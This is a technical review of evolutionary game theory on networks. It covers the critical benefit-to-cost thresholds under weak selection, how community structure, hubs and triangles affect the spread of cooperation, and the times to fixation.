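Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found that selection favours cooperation if the benefit b divided by the cost c is greater than k, the number of neighbours each player has. The rule assumes that every player has the same number of neighbours, the population is much larger than k, selection is weak, and players update by the death-birth rule. Under this rule, a random player gives up its strategy and its neighbours compete to fill the place. On a large ring where each player has four neighbours, the benefit must therefore be more than four times the cost.

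Whether cooperation takes over depends on the update rule. Under birth-death updating, players who earn more are more likely to reproduce, and a reproducing player's strategy replaces that of a random neighbour. A cooperator therefore helps neighbours who compete with it to reproduce. In *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) proved that selection never favours cooperation under this rule if everyone has the same number of neighbours, however the cooperators are arranged at the start.

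### A threshold for any network

Allen and colleagues worked out the exact threshold, b*, for any network under death-birth updating and weak selection. Their method traces each player's strategy back to the neighbour it was copied from, then to the neighbour that player had copied, and so on. Under weak selection, this chain of ancestors is very nearly a random walk on the network. If the walks that start from two players meet, those players have a common ancestor and therefore the same strategy. The longer the walks take to meet on average, the longer the two players are expected to have different strategies.

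Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average meeting times for two players at the ends of a random walk of one, two or three steps. When a place falls vacant, a cooperator next to it competes with the vacant player's other neighbours, who are two steps away from the cooperator. To have an advantage, the cooperator must earn more on average than a random player two steps away. The cooperator always pays c, while its rival sometimes does not, and this disadvantage grows with t₂. But the cooperator's own neighbours, one step away, are more likely to cooperate than the rival's neighbours, who are three steps from the cooperator. This advantage grows with t₃ − t₁. The two balance at

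b* = t₂ / (t₃ − t₁).

If t₃ equals t₁, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. If t₃ is less than t₁, b* is negative, and selection can favour spite, which means paying a cost to harm others.

*Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) gives the meeting times for a network where everyone has k neighbours. They are t₁ = N − 1, t₂ = N − 2 and t₃ = N + N/k − 3, so

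b* = (N − 2) / (N/k − 2).

For a ring of 1,000 players with four neighbours each, b* is 998/248, or 4.02. As N grows, b* approaches k, the threshold in Ohtsuki and colleagues' rule. In a large population, a cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than a defecting rival, so it receives b more than the rival but loses kc by cooperating. The same lead of one cooperating neighbour decided whether the border on the unrewired ring advanced under imitate the best.

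This formula depends only on the size of the population and the number of neighbours. Rewiring the ring therefore leaves b* at 4.02, however many long ties it creates or triangles it destroys, provided that everyone keeps four neighbours and the network stays connected. Ordinary rewiring gives some players more neighbours than others, but this changes b* only a little. By an approximation that Allen and colleagues found reasonable for many networks, b* would be about 4.1 at a rewiring probability of 0.1 and about 4.5 when every tie has moved. Under weak selection, then, small-world shortcuts neither block cooperation nor help it much.

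Allen and colleagues found that their threshold remained accurate in simulations where cooperating reduced a player's reproductive rate by 2.5 per cent. They also calculated b* for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players. It was positive for 71 per cent of them, and every positive value was higher than the average number of neighbours.

The theory also covers ties of unequal strength, and so weak ties in the sociological sense. Suppose every player has one partner with a tie of weight w and k other neighbours with ties of weight 1, and that the weights determine how often two players interact and copy each other. In a large population, b* is (w + k)²/(w² + k). With four ordinary neighbours, b* is about 1.9 if the partner's tie has weight 10, and 5 if it has weight 1. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, describe networks with the same total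 tie weight at each player by their "effective degree", the effective number of neighbours per player. Acquaintances hardly raise this number if most interactions are with one close partner.

### Joining groups that fail alone

In a group of n players who are all tied to one another, a cooperator gets help from one fewer cooperator than a defector does, because it cannot help itself. If payoffs are averages over neighbours, a cooperator earns c + b/(n − 1) less than a defector. Raising b widens this gap, so selection does not favour cooperation at any positive benefit-to-cost ratio, and the critical ratio b* is −(n − 1).

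Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues calculated b* for different ways of joining such groups. Most of their formulas keep only the leading term, so they are accurate only for large groups. The table compares the formulas with exact values for groups of ten.

| Structure | b* for large n | Leading term at n = 100 | Leading term at n = 10 | Exact value at n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, one tie | n² | 10,000 | 100 | 99.9 |
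| Two groups, one player between them | 2n²/5 | 4,000 | 40 | 43.9 |
| Two groups, two players in a chain between them | 4n | 400 | 40 | 20.3 |
| Ring of five groups, one tie between neighbouring groups | 5n/3 | 167 | 16.7 | 14.2 |

The general formula for a ring of L groups is nL/(L − 2). The leading term for five groups joined through one central player is the same as for a ring of five. At n = 10, the leading terms for one and two central players are equal, but the exact thresholds differ by a factor of two.

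Cooperation is possible in all these structures, but the benefit it requires, b*, is very high for two large groups joined by one tie. When a single player sits between two groups of n players, giving that player one more neighbour, from outside both groups, lowers b* from about 2n²/5 to about 9n/2, or from 4,000 to 450 for groups of 100. As the chain between two groups gets very long, b* falls towards 2, because most players are then in the chain and have only two neighbours.

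Fotouhi and colleagues found the same improvement in less regular networks. They took four random networks, of which three favoured spite and the fourth had a b* of about 43. After they linked players in different networks with a probability of 0.01, the combined network had a b* of about 14. They also took four real friendship networks, from two classes of schoolchildren, a karate club and a high school, and split each into communities. In every case b* was lower for the whole network than for any of its communities.

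Part of that difference comes from size. If everyone has four neighbours, the formula gives a b* of 4.3 for 100 players, 6 for 20 and 16 for 10, so splitting any sparse network into small pieces raises b*. These comparisons show that joined groups do better than separate ones, but not whether few ties do better than many.

### Why few ties do better than many

Suppose ties between groups are so rare that each group ends up with a single strategy before another arrives from outside. The chance of a takeover then depends on competition within and between groups. Within a group, cooperators always earn less than defectors. But each member of a cooperative group earns b − c, while members of a defecting group earn nothing, so a player who copies someone in another group is more likely to bring cooperation into a defecting group than defection into a cooperative one.

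With L fully connected groups of n players, selection favours cooperation if the gain between groups exceeds the loss within them:

(L − 1)(b − c) > L × (n − 2)/2 × (c + b/(n − 1)).

A single group has no gain. With two groups of ten, the condition is b − c > 8(c + b/9). The loss within the groups cancels eight ninths of b, leaving b/9 > 9c, so b/c must exceed 81. With five groups of ten, the gain is 4(b − c) and the loss is 20(c + b/9), so b/c must exceed 13.5. These thresholds match an exact formula that Allen and colleagues derived for islands with rare migration. Fotouhi and colleagues get higher values, 99.9 and 14.2, because their connecting players have extra neighbours.

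More ties between the groups weaken the advantage. Defectors can then exploit cooperators in other groups, and strategies mix before any group has become uniform. Suppose each player keeps its nine ties within a group of ten and has the same number of ties outside it. The formula for equal numbers of neighbours gives these thresholds:

| Outside ties per player | b* for two groups of ten | b* for five groups of ten |
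|---|---|---|
| almost none | 81 | 13.5 |
| 1 | cooperation never favoured | 16 |
| 5 | cooperation never favoured | 30.5 |
| 10 | cooperation never favoured | 76 |

According to the formula, selection can favour cooperation only if the population is more than twice as large as the number of neighbours each player has. Two fully connected groups barely meet this condition, and a single outside tie per player is enough to break it. Five groups fail it only when each player has 16 or more outside ties.

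With two groups, b* is also sensitive to differences in their size. Allen and colleagues' formula for rare migration gives a b* of 81 for groups of ten and ten, 102 for eleven and nine, and 422 for twelve and eight. With thirteen and seven, selection never favours cooperation.

Even above the threshold, selection may help cooperators only slightly. In five groups of ten, with b = 20, c = 1 and a selection strength of 0.01, a lone cooperator takes over in about 2.2 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent if payoffs made no difference. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) warns that comparing networks by b* alone is incomplete. A network's b* is the threshold above which selection helps cooperators, but it does not measure how much selection helps them above it.

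### Joined stars

A star is a hub with n neighbours, called leaves, who have no other ties. A random walk on a star alternates between the hub and a leaf, so walks of one step and three steps from the same starting point either both end at the hub or both end at a leaf. That makes t₃ equal to t₁, so no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation.

Joining two large stars changes this. Allen and colleagues calculate that b* is 2.5 if a tie connects the two hubs, 3 if it connects a hub to a leaf, and 2.8 if it connects two leaves. These thresholds do not grow with the size of the stars, and joining the hubs of two stars with ten leaves each gives about 2.7. In a fully connected group, a larger b increases the cooperators' disadvantage, which cancels most of what they gain between groups. A larger b does not affect competition within a star, so cooperators keep their gain between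 stars.

Fotouhi and colleagues found that two joined stars favour cooperation most when they are equal in size. If one star has ten times as many leaves as the other, b* rises to about 4.5. For a ring of m large stars joined at their hubs, b* is (3m − 1)/(2m − 2), which is 1.75 for five stars and approaches 1.5 as m grows. Players in such a ring have about two neighbours on average, so b* is below the average number of neighbours, which did not happen in any of the 1.3 million random networks. The benefit depends on both the hubs and the scarce ties between them, since a single star has the most extreme hub possible and does nothing for cooperation.

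### Communities under strong imitation

In simulations where players imitate the best, having few ties between groups has mixed effects. In the two real networks studied by Lozano and colleagues, described earlier, cooperation fell steeply with temptation among email users but hardly changed among users of an encryption program. To find out how much the communities contributed, the researchers scrambled both networks by swapping ties at random while keeping everyone's number of neighbours the same. This removes the communities but leaves the hubs.

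The scrambled networks behaved almost alike, so the difference between the originals came from how their ties were arranged. The email network had more cooperators than its scrambled version when temptation was close to 1 and fewer when it was close to 2. The encryption network showed the opposite pattern, because the few ties between its communities limited the spread of cooperation at low temptation and of defection at high temptation.

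The communities also differed in how evenly ties were spread among their members. In the email network, the best-connected member of a community had fairly close to the average number of ties, while in many of the encryption network's communities, one member had far more ties than the rest. Lozano and colleagues argue that such a local hub stabilises its community because most members are tied directly to it and tend to copy it. They add that if a less connected member picks up a different strategy from outside, the hub's influence makes it hard for that strategy to spread.

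They tested this on four artificial networks of 10,000 players, divided into 75 communities of about 133. Half the players cooperated at the start. The network letters below follow the paper's text, but its table of network statistics swaps B and C.

| Network | Local hubs | Ties between communities | Result as temptation rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | many | High cooperation at first, then a steep fall |
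| B | yes | many | High cooperation |
| C | no | few | Lower peak and a sharp fall |
| D | yes | few | About half the players cooperate throughout |

The labels "few" and "many" are not consistent across rows. By the probabilities the paper gives, players in B have between three and four outside ties each and about six inside their community. Players in C have about seven outside and 20 inside, so C, labelled as having few, has more outside ties per player than B. Outside ties are sparse only in D, where about one player in seven has one. The probability printed for A is probably a misprint, because it would give each player nearly 500 outside ties, far too many for the communities to remain distinct.

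In D, the share of cooperators stayed near its starting value of one half at every level of temptation. This may be because strategies rarely spread between communities, so most communities kept whichever strategy their hub had spread early on. Adding ties between communities with hubs, as in B, raised cooperation. Scarce ties therefore held cooperation back in these simulations, but they also kept it from collapsing where temptation was high.

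### Why the two approaches disagree

The two lines of research use different measures, and neither works well under the other's rules. Under the imitate-the-best rule, a lone cooperator disappears at once, so its chance of taking over is zero on every network and can't be used to compare them. Under weak selection, the share of cooperators in a half-and-half population drifts up and down almost at random, so measuring it after a few rounds gives little information about the network.

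The starting mixture alone does not cause the disagreement. *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026) gives the chance of a takeover from any starting arrangement under weak selection. If payoffs made no difference and everyone had the same number of neighbours, this chance would equal the starting share of cooperators. Payoffs change it by an amount that depends on how long pairs of players have different strategies. If cooperators are scattered at random, two players can differ only while their ancestral walks have not met, however many cooperators there were at the start. Starting with more cooperators makes the effect of payoffs larger but does not change b*.

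When a single tie joins a fully connected group of ten cooperators to a fully connected group of ten defectors, only one defector switches to cooperation under imitate the best. The switch spreads no further because the new cooperator earns less than the groupmates who exploit it. A single long tie on the ring also converts only one defector.

Under weak selection, cooperation can eventually spread through the whole population over the same tie. Each time a strategy is copied across the tie, it has about a one in ten chance of taking over the other group, because players often copy neighbours who earn less. Cooperation can cross the tie repeatedly by chance, and it crosses slightly more often than defection because cooperative groups earn more. Under imitate the best, there is only one attempt, and the outcome is always the same.

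The internal structure of the groups also matters more under strong imitation. If a fully connected group starts with a random mixture of cooperators and defectors, every member sees every other, and a defector has the highest payoff. Everyone then defects after one round, except perhaps a player with a tie outside the group. Cooperation survives only if the whole group starts out cooperating, which happens about once in a thousand times for ten players. Cooperation did much better in Lozano and colleagues' communities, where members do not all see one another.

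*Community structure benefits the fixation of cooperation under strong selection* (2014) counts how many simulation runs end with everyone cooperating when payoffs strongly affect copying. Cooperation took over more easily on a scientific collaboration network than on randomised versions of it, and the same held for an artificial network with communities. The proposed explanation is that once cooperators dominate a community, they can last there a long time, which gives them more chances to win over the rest of the network. In this account, having few ties between communities protects cooperators, but they still need some ties to spread.

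### How long a takeover takes

A high chance of takeover may matter little if it takes too long. In *Voter model on the two-clique graph*, Masuda (2014) studied how long two fully connected groups take to agree when players copy each other regardless of payoff. This is a good guide to weak selection, where payoffs hardly affect how long takeover takes. He found that the time grows in proportion to group size if each player has about one tie to the other group, but with the square of group size if only a few ties join the groups.

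If a single tie joins two groups of n players and each player updates about once a round, the player at either end copies across the tie about once in n rounds. The copied strategy takes over its new group in about one of n attempts. Either group can convert the other, so two groups that disagree take about n²/2 rounds to agree, which is 50 rounds for groups of ten and 5,000 for groups of 100. If every player in two groups of 100 had at least one outside tie, Masuda's results imply that agreement would take only about 140 rounds from an even mixture of strategies.

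With two equal groups, one outside tie per player makes agreement fast, but selection then no longer favours cooperation at any benefit. With five groups of ten, this trade-off almost disappears. One outside tie per player raises the threshold b* only from 13.5 to 16, and agreement no longer depends on a rare crossing between groups. Using fewer outside ties would lower b* slightly but make agreement much slower.

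More ties do not always make a takeover faster. *Voter model on networks partitioned into two cliques of arbitrary sizes* (2019) modelled two groups that started with opposite strategies, again with blind copying. When one group held nine tenths of the players, cutting about 98 per cent of the ties between the groups in a fully connected population shortened the average time to agreement by about 76 per cent. But the number of cross-ties that gave the fastest agreement grew as N to the power 3/2, so each player in a large population still had many outside ties. The result therefore does not show that groups joined by only a handful of ties agree faster. *Counterintuitive properties of the fixation time in network-structured populations* (2014) found that even in a ring of four players, adding a diagonal tie makes a successful takeover slower.

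*Predicting success of cooperators across arbitrary heterogeneous environmental landscapes* (2026) confirms that separation can slow cooperation even where it improves the odds. The study varies the benefit of cooperation from place to place instead of varying the ties. If places with high and low benefits alternate in a chessboard pattern, the population soon reaches full cooperation once the average benefit is high enough. If the high-benefit places lie together, cooperation has better prospects in principle, but cooperators and defectors coexist for so long that fixation takes orders of magnitude longer. Many runs had not finished when the simulation stopped, so this would look like a failure to take over in a short simulation.

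*Coupling with opinion dynamics promotes prosocial behavior in multilayer networks* (2026) notes that on ordinary networks, a higher chance of takeover often comes with a slower one. It adds a second layer of ties, through which players influence each other's opinions. On four artificial networks, this lengthened successful takeovers by at most about 10 per cent, even where it helped cooperation. On one real network, successful takeovers took up to 2.8 times as long.

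Under birth-death updating, which normally hinders cooperation, the threshold can also fall, but takeover then takes longer. In *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks*, Chowdhury (2026) proves that any network of at least six players with a path that visits everyone can have unequal tie weights that bring the threshold as close to 1 as desired. The construction uses two small groups, each built around a player whom others rarely replace and whose strategy its followers quickly copy. The groups then compete as units, one earning b − c per player and the other nothing, much like the fully connected groups above.

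The threshold comes close to 1 only when the weights differ enormously. Almost all copying then happens between players who already share a strategy, so players make many attempts before any strategy changes. For a fixed number of players, cooperation takes longer to take over as the contrast between strong and weak ties increases.

Ties that change over time may shorten this delay. *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks* (2023) compares fixed networks of two communities with networks that switch between structures. On a fixed network, the two communities tend to keep different strategies for a long time, until defectors spread into the cooperative one. On changing networks, cooperators spread quickly in both communities, so they take over more often and sooner.

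## How hubs change the outcome

In small-world networks most players have about the same number of neighbours, but many real networks contain hubs. Simulations on networks with hubs often end with far more cooperators. The standard example is the scale-free network, in which the number of players with k neighbours falls as a power of k, so most players have few ties and a handful, the hubs, have very many.

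The usual method for building a network with hubs, by Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert, adds players one at a time. Each new player forms a fixed number of ties and favours players who already have many. With two ties per new player and 10,000 players, the average player has four neighbours, but about 24 players have 50 or more.

### Why a cooperating hub gains and a defecting hub loses

Suppose a hub has 50 neighbours who have no other ties. Everyone plays the temptation version with b = 1.5 and adds up their payoffs. Most studies of hubs use the replicator rule, which divides the difference in income between two players by the largest difference possible. That largest difference is b times the number of neighbours of the better-connected player, here 1.5 × 50 = 75.

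| Cooperating neighbours | Income of a cooperating hub | Chance that each defecting neighbour switches | Income of a defecting hub | Chance that each cooperating neighbour switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | no defectors left | 75 | 100% |
| 25 | 25 | 31% | 37.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 11% | 15 | 20% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.7% | 3 | 4% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2% |

A defecting hub always earns more than a cooperating hub with the same neighbours. But its neighbours copy it, and each one that does stops adding to its income. If 25 neighbours cooperate at the start, the defecting hub can expect to be ahead only in the first round, with its income falling from 37.5 to about 19 after one round and about 11 after three. A cooperating hub starts at 25 and can expect to earn about 33 after one round and 45 after three, because each neighbour that copies it adds 1 to its income.

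Defectors on a ring also get lower payoffs once their neighbours have copied them. A hub differs because its payoff is so much higher than its neighbours' that they copy it whether it cooperates or defects. Once they have, the hub's payoff stays high only if it cooperates.

A cooperating hub needs at least two cooperating neighbours before cooperation can spread from it. In the table, a hub with only one earns 1, while each defector around it earns 1.5, so nobody copies it.

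### From one hub to the next

A defecting hub becomes easy to convert to cooperation once its neighbours have copied its defection, provided that it is tied to a successful cooperator. Li, Wu and colleagues illustrated this in *Prisoner's dilemma in structured scale-free networks* (2009) with two hubs joined by a tie. Suppose each hub also has 49 leaves, which are neighbours with no other ties. The left hub and all the leaves cooperate, the right hub defects, and b is again 1.5.

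The left hub earns 49 and the right hub 75, so the left hub could now copy the right one. The chance of this is only about 0.7 per cent, because the left hub picks that neighbour one time in 50 and then copies it with probability 26/75. The right hub's leaves have no other neighbours and earn nothing, so they all switch to defection at once. The right hub then earns only 1.5, all of it from the left hub, which no longer has any reason to copy it. In each later round the right hub copies the left one with a probability of about 1.3 per cent, so it switches to cooperation after about 80 rounds on average.

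Li and colleagues argue that the right hub's leaves follow it back to cooperation, but the leaves do not do so at first because they earn more than the hub. Each leaf earns 1.5 from the hub, while the hub earns 1 from its partner. One cooperating leaf raises the hub's income to 2 and starts the process in the table. In Li and colleagues' simulations, such leaves appeared because leaves sometimes copied one another at random. Cooperation in the right star fell almost to zero, then the hub switched and cooperators took over.

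The outcome changes if a player with only two ties stands between the hubs. When this player cooperates, it earns 1 from the left hub and gives the right hub 1.5. The right hub earns more than this player, its only cooperating neighbour, so it never copies the player's strategy. Li and colleagues put ten players between the two stars and found that the right star stayed almost entirely defecting. A player between the hubs can copy the cooperating hub's strategy but doesn't gain its income, like the lone defector at the end of a long tie on the ring. A direct tie between the hubs works because a failing hub can compare its income with the other hub's 49.

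Cooperation also requires hubs to copy each other slowly. Under imitate the best, the left hub would copy the right hub, which scored 75, in the first round, and everyone would defect after two rounds. *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?* (2005) reports that results on Barabási–Albert networks depend strongly on the players' update rule, so hubs matter less than the first simulations suggested.

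### Cooperation levels on scale-free networks

Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco ran those first simulations and reported in 2005 that cooperation became the dominant strategy on scale-free networks at every temptation they tried. Li and colleagues reran the comparison for more than 50,000 rounds with 10,000 players, half of whom started as cooperators. On Barabási–Albert networks, everyone cooperated up to a temptation of b = 1.4. Cooperation remained widespread above that, but when players had eight neighbours on average, it fell to about 40 per cent at b = 2, so it was not always dominant on the denser networks.

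In *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) separated the effect of having hubs from the effect of how hubs connect. They used 10,000 players and compared four networks: one where everyone is tied to everyone, a random network with mild differences in the number of neighbours, a scale-free network with ties placed at random, and a Barabási–Albert network with the same distribution of neighbour counts as the third. They also varied what a cooperator loses to a defector, instead of fixing it at zero.

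Cooperators survived in the Prisoner's Dilemma even with mild differences between players, and did better on the random scale-free network. They did best on the Barabási–Albert network, where the oldest players have the most ties and are also tied to one another. There, cooperators beat defectors at every temptation up to 2 if a cooperator lost nothing when it met a defector. As that loss grew, cooperation broke down on every network, and Santos and colleagues conclude that the loss threatens cooperation more than the temptation does. Results from the temptation version, where the loss is zero, therefore show the conditions in which hubs help cooperation most. In the donation game, a cooperating hub loses c to each defecting neighbour, so a hub with 40 of them loses 40c.

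According to Santos and colleagues, the many long ties in these networks keep cooperators from forming compact clusters, which helps defectors when cooperators lose something to them. Differences in players' number of neighbours help cooperators, and this effect was larger in the team's simulations. Ties between hubs then restore some of the clustering, but mainly among the few best-connected players.

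Li and colleagues tested what happens when hubs are far apart. In their "structured" scale-free network, newcomers form ties only with a small set of active players, and one active player becomes inactive after each arrival. The network becomes a long chain of tight groups. The number of neighbours per player has the same distribution as in the Barabási–Albert network, but the clustering coefficient is 5/6 instead of nearly zero. The shortest route between two hubs with at least 50 ties passes through more than 100 players on average, compared with slightly more than one in the Barabási–Albert network.

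All players cooperated on both networks up to b = 1.4, but above that cooperation fell much faster on the chain. At b = 2, the chain had half as many cooperators as the Barabási–Albert network when there were four neighbours per player, and none when there were eight. In this case, a shortage of long ties held cooperation back on the chain, even though it has hubs and triangles.

Yun, Masuda and Kahng (2010), in *Diversity and critical behavior in prisoner's dilemma game*, varied this shortage directly. Their network starts as a single tie between two players. The first step adds two new players, each tied to both of the original ones, to form a diamond. Each later step does the same to every side of the existing diamonds. Whenever a diamond forms, the tie between its two older players is kept as a shortcut with probability p. Each step doubles the number of non-shortcut ties that existing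 players have, so the earliest players become hubs, and the shortcuts kept from early steps connect them directly.

Yun and colleagues studied a network of 10,924 players, built in seven steps. They counted players as permanent cooperators if they never defected in the last 10,000 rounds. With no shortcuts, relatively few players were permanent cooperators, even at a temptation of b = 1. With all the shortcuts, nearly everyone cooperated permanently up to a critical temptation, where cooperation dropped suddenly. With only some of the shortcuts, permanent cooperators formed scattered clusters of many sizes around hubs. At b = 1.7, these clusters began to join into one large cluster when about a tenth of the shortcuts were present.

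Links between hubs may not account for all of this gain. The full set of shortcuts also raises the average number of neighbours from three to four and adds triangles. Three quarters of the shortcuts have a player with only six ties at one end. Still, the result agrees with the two-star example and with the structured network, where hubs that were not linked to each other did not convert each other.

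### One core or several

Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues (2007), in *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies*, studied where cooperators are in a network. They simulated 4,000 players with four neighbours each on average, on Barabási–Albert networks and on random networks without hubs. The players started as a random mixture of cooperators and defectors and used the replicator rule. After at least 5,000 rounds, the researchers followed each player for another 10,000 and sorted them into permanent cooperators, permanent defectors and players who kept changing. Players who kept changing were the largest group over a wide range of values for the temptation to defect.

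Permanent cooperators on the scale-free networks always formed a single connected core that contained the hubs. On the random networks, they formed one core only when b was close to 1. At higher values they formed several cores, each surrounded by players who kept switching strategies. Permanent defectors formed several groups on the scale-free networks, while on the random networks their groups merged into one before cooperation disappeared.

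Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues give a condition for a core to last: each member must earn more from its cooperating neighbours than any defector next to it earns, which is b times the number of cooperators around that defector. At b = 1.5, a member with four cooperating neighbours is safe if no defector beside it has more than two. A hub with 40 cooperating neighbours is safe even if a defector beside it has 26, and most defectors have fewer than 26 neighbours in total.

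Fragmentation matters because small, separate cores have a larger share of their members on the edge. On the random networks, the share of permanent cooperators with at least one tie to a player who kept switching rose steeply as soon as b exceeded 1, and the number of permanent cooperators then collapsed. On the scale-free networks, far fewer permanent cooperators had such a tie, and the core lost its outer members gradually as b rose. Hubs hold the core together by joining loops of cooperators that would otherwise be separate. A random network has as many ties per player, including many long ones, but they do not connect its cores in this way.

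Scale-free networks have no advantage at low temptation. In a small range just above b = 1, the random networks had more permanent cooperators than the scale-free ones, and every cooperator on the random networks was permanent. Hubs mainly determine how much cooperation survives when temptation is high.

Cores may also have a spatial structure. Networks with both hubs and many triangles behave as if players had positions in a hidden space and linked mostly to others nearby. *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks* (2017) finds that cooperators on such networks gather in particular regions of this space, and that this arrangement shields them from defectors, much as a compact block does on a lattice.

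### Adding triangles to a network with hubs

Barabási–Albert networks have almost no triangles. In *Enhancement of cooperation in highly clustered scale-free networks*, Assenza, Gómez-Gardeñes and Latora (2008) added triangles without changing the distribution of the number of neighbours per player. Each new player forms three ties. The first goes to an existing player, with the usual preference for well-connected ones. Each of the other two goes, with a chosen probability, to a neighbour of that player, which closes a triangle. Varying this probability gave clustering coefficients from 0 to 0.65 in networks of 5,000 players. The researchers averaged 1,000 runs for each setting.

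In networks with a clustering coefficient of 0.65, almost everyone cooperated up to b = 2, whereas in networks without triangles cooperation declined steadily from b = 1. The clustered networks lost nearly all their cooperators between b = 2 and b = 2.5. Temptations this high are above the usual range, because two players who took turns exploiting each other would earn more than two cooperators.

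| Clustering coefficient | Temptation at which 5 per cent cooperate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 |
| 0.20 | 2.7 |
| 0.33 | 2.6 |
| 0.46 | 2.5 |
| 0.65 | 2.4 |

Cooperation falls much more sharply as b rises in networks with more triangles. At b = 2.3, cooperation was 35 per cent in networks with clustering coefficients of 0.33 and 0.65. It dropped to 5 per cent at b = 2.4 in the more clustered network, but only at b = 2.6 in the less clustered one.

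Assenza and colleagues attribute the difference to which players start defecting first. In networks without triangles, players with few or moderately many neighbours become defectors, while nearly all players above a certain number of neighbours still cooperate. That number rises with b, so the hubs are the last to defect and sustain a low level of cooperation. In highly clustered networks, defection spreads to players regardless of how many neighbours they have, so no group of cooperating hubs remains.

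Triangles help at lower temptations because they give a hub's small neighbours a payoff that doesn't come from the hub. Suppose the 50 neighbours of a defecting hub are linked in pairs and all cooperate, with b = 1.5. Each gets 1 from its partner and picks the hub only half the time, so about half of them still cooperate after the first round. Without the pairs, all of them would have switched to defection.

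The same delay may help explain the collapse at high temptation. The defecting hub still earns about 38 after that round instead of nothing, and it has more time to convert the hubs it is tied to.

These results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, whose clustered scale-free network did worse than the unclustered one. The networks differ in how far apart their hubs are. In Assenza and colleagues' networks, the number of neighbours a player has is unrelated to the number its neighbours have, while in Li and colleagues' chain, hubs are tied almost only to players with few neighbours. Triangles thus seem to add to the effect of hubs that can reach one another, but cannot replace the connections between hubs.

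### Small worlds with a few hubs

All the networks above differ from a small world in many ways. In *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on heterogeneous Newman-Watts small-world network*, Fu, Liu and Wang kept the ring and changed only where the long ties end. They placed 2,001 players on a ring with four local neighbours each and added 1,000 long ties. Each long tie joined a random player to one of a chosen set of hubs. The network is an ordinary small world if every player belongs to the set. With 41 hubs, each hub has about 28 ties.

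The number of long ties was the same throughout, so any difference in cooperation came from their arrangement. Under the replicator rule, cooperation peaked when a small share of players were hubs. It nearly died out when the long ties led to random players and the temptation to defect was high, and it was also low when all 1,000 long ties led to a single player.

According to Fu and colleagues, cooperation is low with one hub because, if that hub defects, defection spreads around the whole ring and no cooperating hub remains to reverse it. With several hubs, joined by long ties or by the ring itself, a defecting hub lowers cooperation for a while and then copies another hub. In a network with 41 hubs, the final level of cooperation was almost the same whether 20, 50 or 80 per cent of players cooperated at the start. Raising the number of long ties from 800 to 1,200 at b = 1.1 increased cooperation,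 though Fu and colleagues expect it to fall again if ties become so numerous that nearly everyone meets everyone.

A single influential player can do lasting damage to cooperation when influence runs only one way. Kim and colleagues simulated 1,024 players on a lattice, each with eight neighbours, and gave one player about 200 distant followers as well. The followers played against this player and could copy it, but it earned nothing from them and could not copy them. Payoffs were averaged over neighbours, and players copied the best performer in their neighbourhood but occasionally chose a strategy at random. At b = 1.3, cooperation stayed at about 76 per cent most of the time but sometimes collapsed suddenly.

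A cooperator can earn at most 1 on this scale. If the influential player defects with six cooperating neighbours, it earns 6 × 1.3/8 = 0.98, just too little to beat the best cooperators. With seven it earns 1.14, more than any cooperator can, and its followers all over the lattice defect together. An ordinary hub would earn less once its followers defected. The influential player earns less only when its eight local neighbours defect, and by then the followers' own neighbours have started to defect too.

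Recovery was gradual, with the gap shrinking by about two thirds every 4.4 rounds. Long ties made collapses more frequent. The typical long wait between two collapses fell from about 1,945 rounds without them to 993 when the number of added long ties was about a tenth of the number of players. According to the paper's text, long ties slowed recovery at b = 1.3, where most players cooperate and a new tie is likely to give a defector someone to exploit, but sped it up at b = 1.45, where about 60 per cent cooperate. A figure caption reverses these two results, but the explanation about defectors fits the text.

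Real networks can produce similar jumps without one-way influence. Holme, Trusina and colleagues (2003), in *Prisoners' dilemma in real-world acquaintance networks*, simulated imitate the best, with occasional random reversals of strategy, on two online communities, a network of email contacts and a karate club. The share of cooperators stayed near one level for a long time, then jumped to another. In the community they examined in most detail, which had 29,341 members, a single player's reversal could cause such a jump. The players with the largest effects all had at least 111 ties, though the effect of a hub's reversal also depended on what everyone else was doing at the time.

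The hubs in these networks had few ties to one another. In that community, each of the ten best-connected members had an average of 1.6 ties to the other nine, compared with the 6.0 expected if ties were random and everyone kept the same number of ties. To test whether this mattered, Holme and colleagues took Barabási–Albert networks of 20,000 players and removed the ties between a few of the largest hubs. Cooperation then moved in steps, as on the real networks. When they instead tied all the largest hubs together, the steps vanished, but brief spikes became larger and wider because a hub that switched strategy now affected the others.

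Much of the cooperation on these networks therefore depends on a few well-connected players. *Robustness of cooperation on scale-free networks under continuous topological change* (2013) cites simulations in which cooperation withstood the removal of random players extremely well but declined rapidly when the removals targeted hubs.

### When many ties bring no extra income

The argument that hubs favour cooperation relies on adding up each player's payoffs, so that a player with 50 neighbours can earn far more than one with four. Suppose 40 of a cooperating hub's 50 neighbours cooperate, and one of its defecting neighbours has four neighbours, three of them cooperators. With b = 1.5, the hub's total is 40 and the defector's is 4.5. If payoffs are averaged over neighbours instead, no cooperator can earn more than 1, however many neighbours it has. The hub then earns 0.8 and the defector 1.13,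 so the hub may copy the defector.

Fu and colleagues repeated their simulations with averaged payoffs at b = 1.1 and 1.3. Cooperation hardly changed as they went from one hub to none. In *Sparse cliques trump scale-free networks in coordination and competition*, Gianetto and Heydari (2016) also averaged payoffs, for players who can respond to a partner's last move. On average over four games, the Barabási–Albert network had the least cooperation of all the networks they tested, including the fully connected network, in which everyone is tied to everyone. They attribute this partly to defectors invading the hubs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, though, it did better than the fully connected network.

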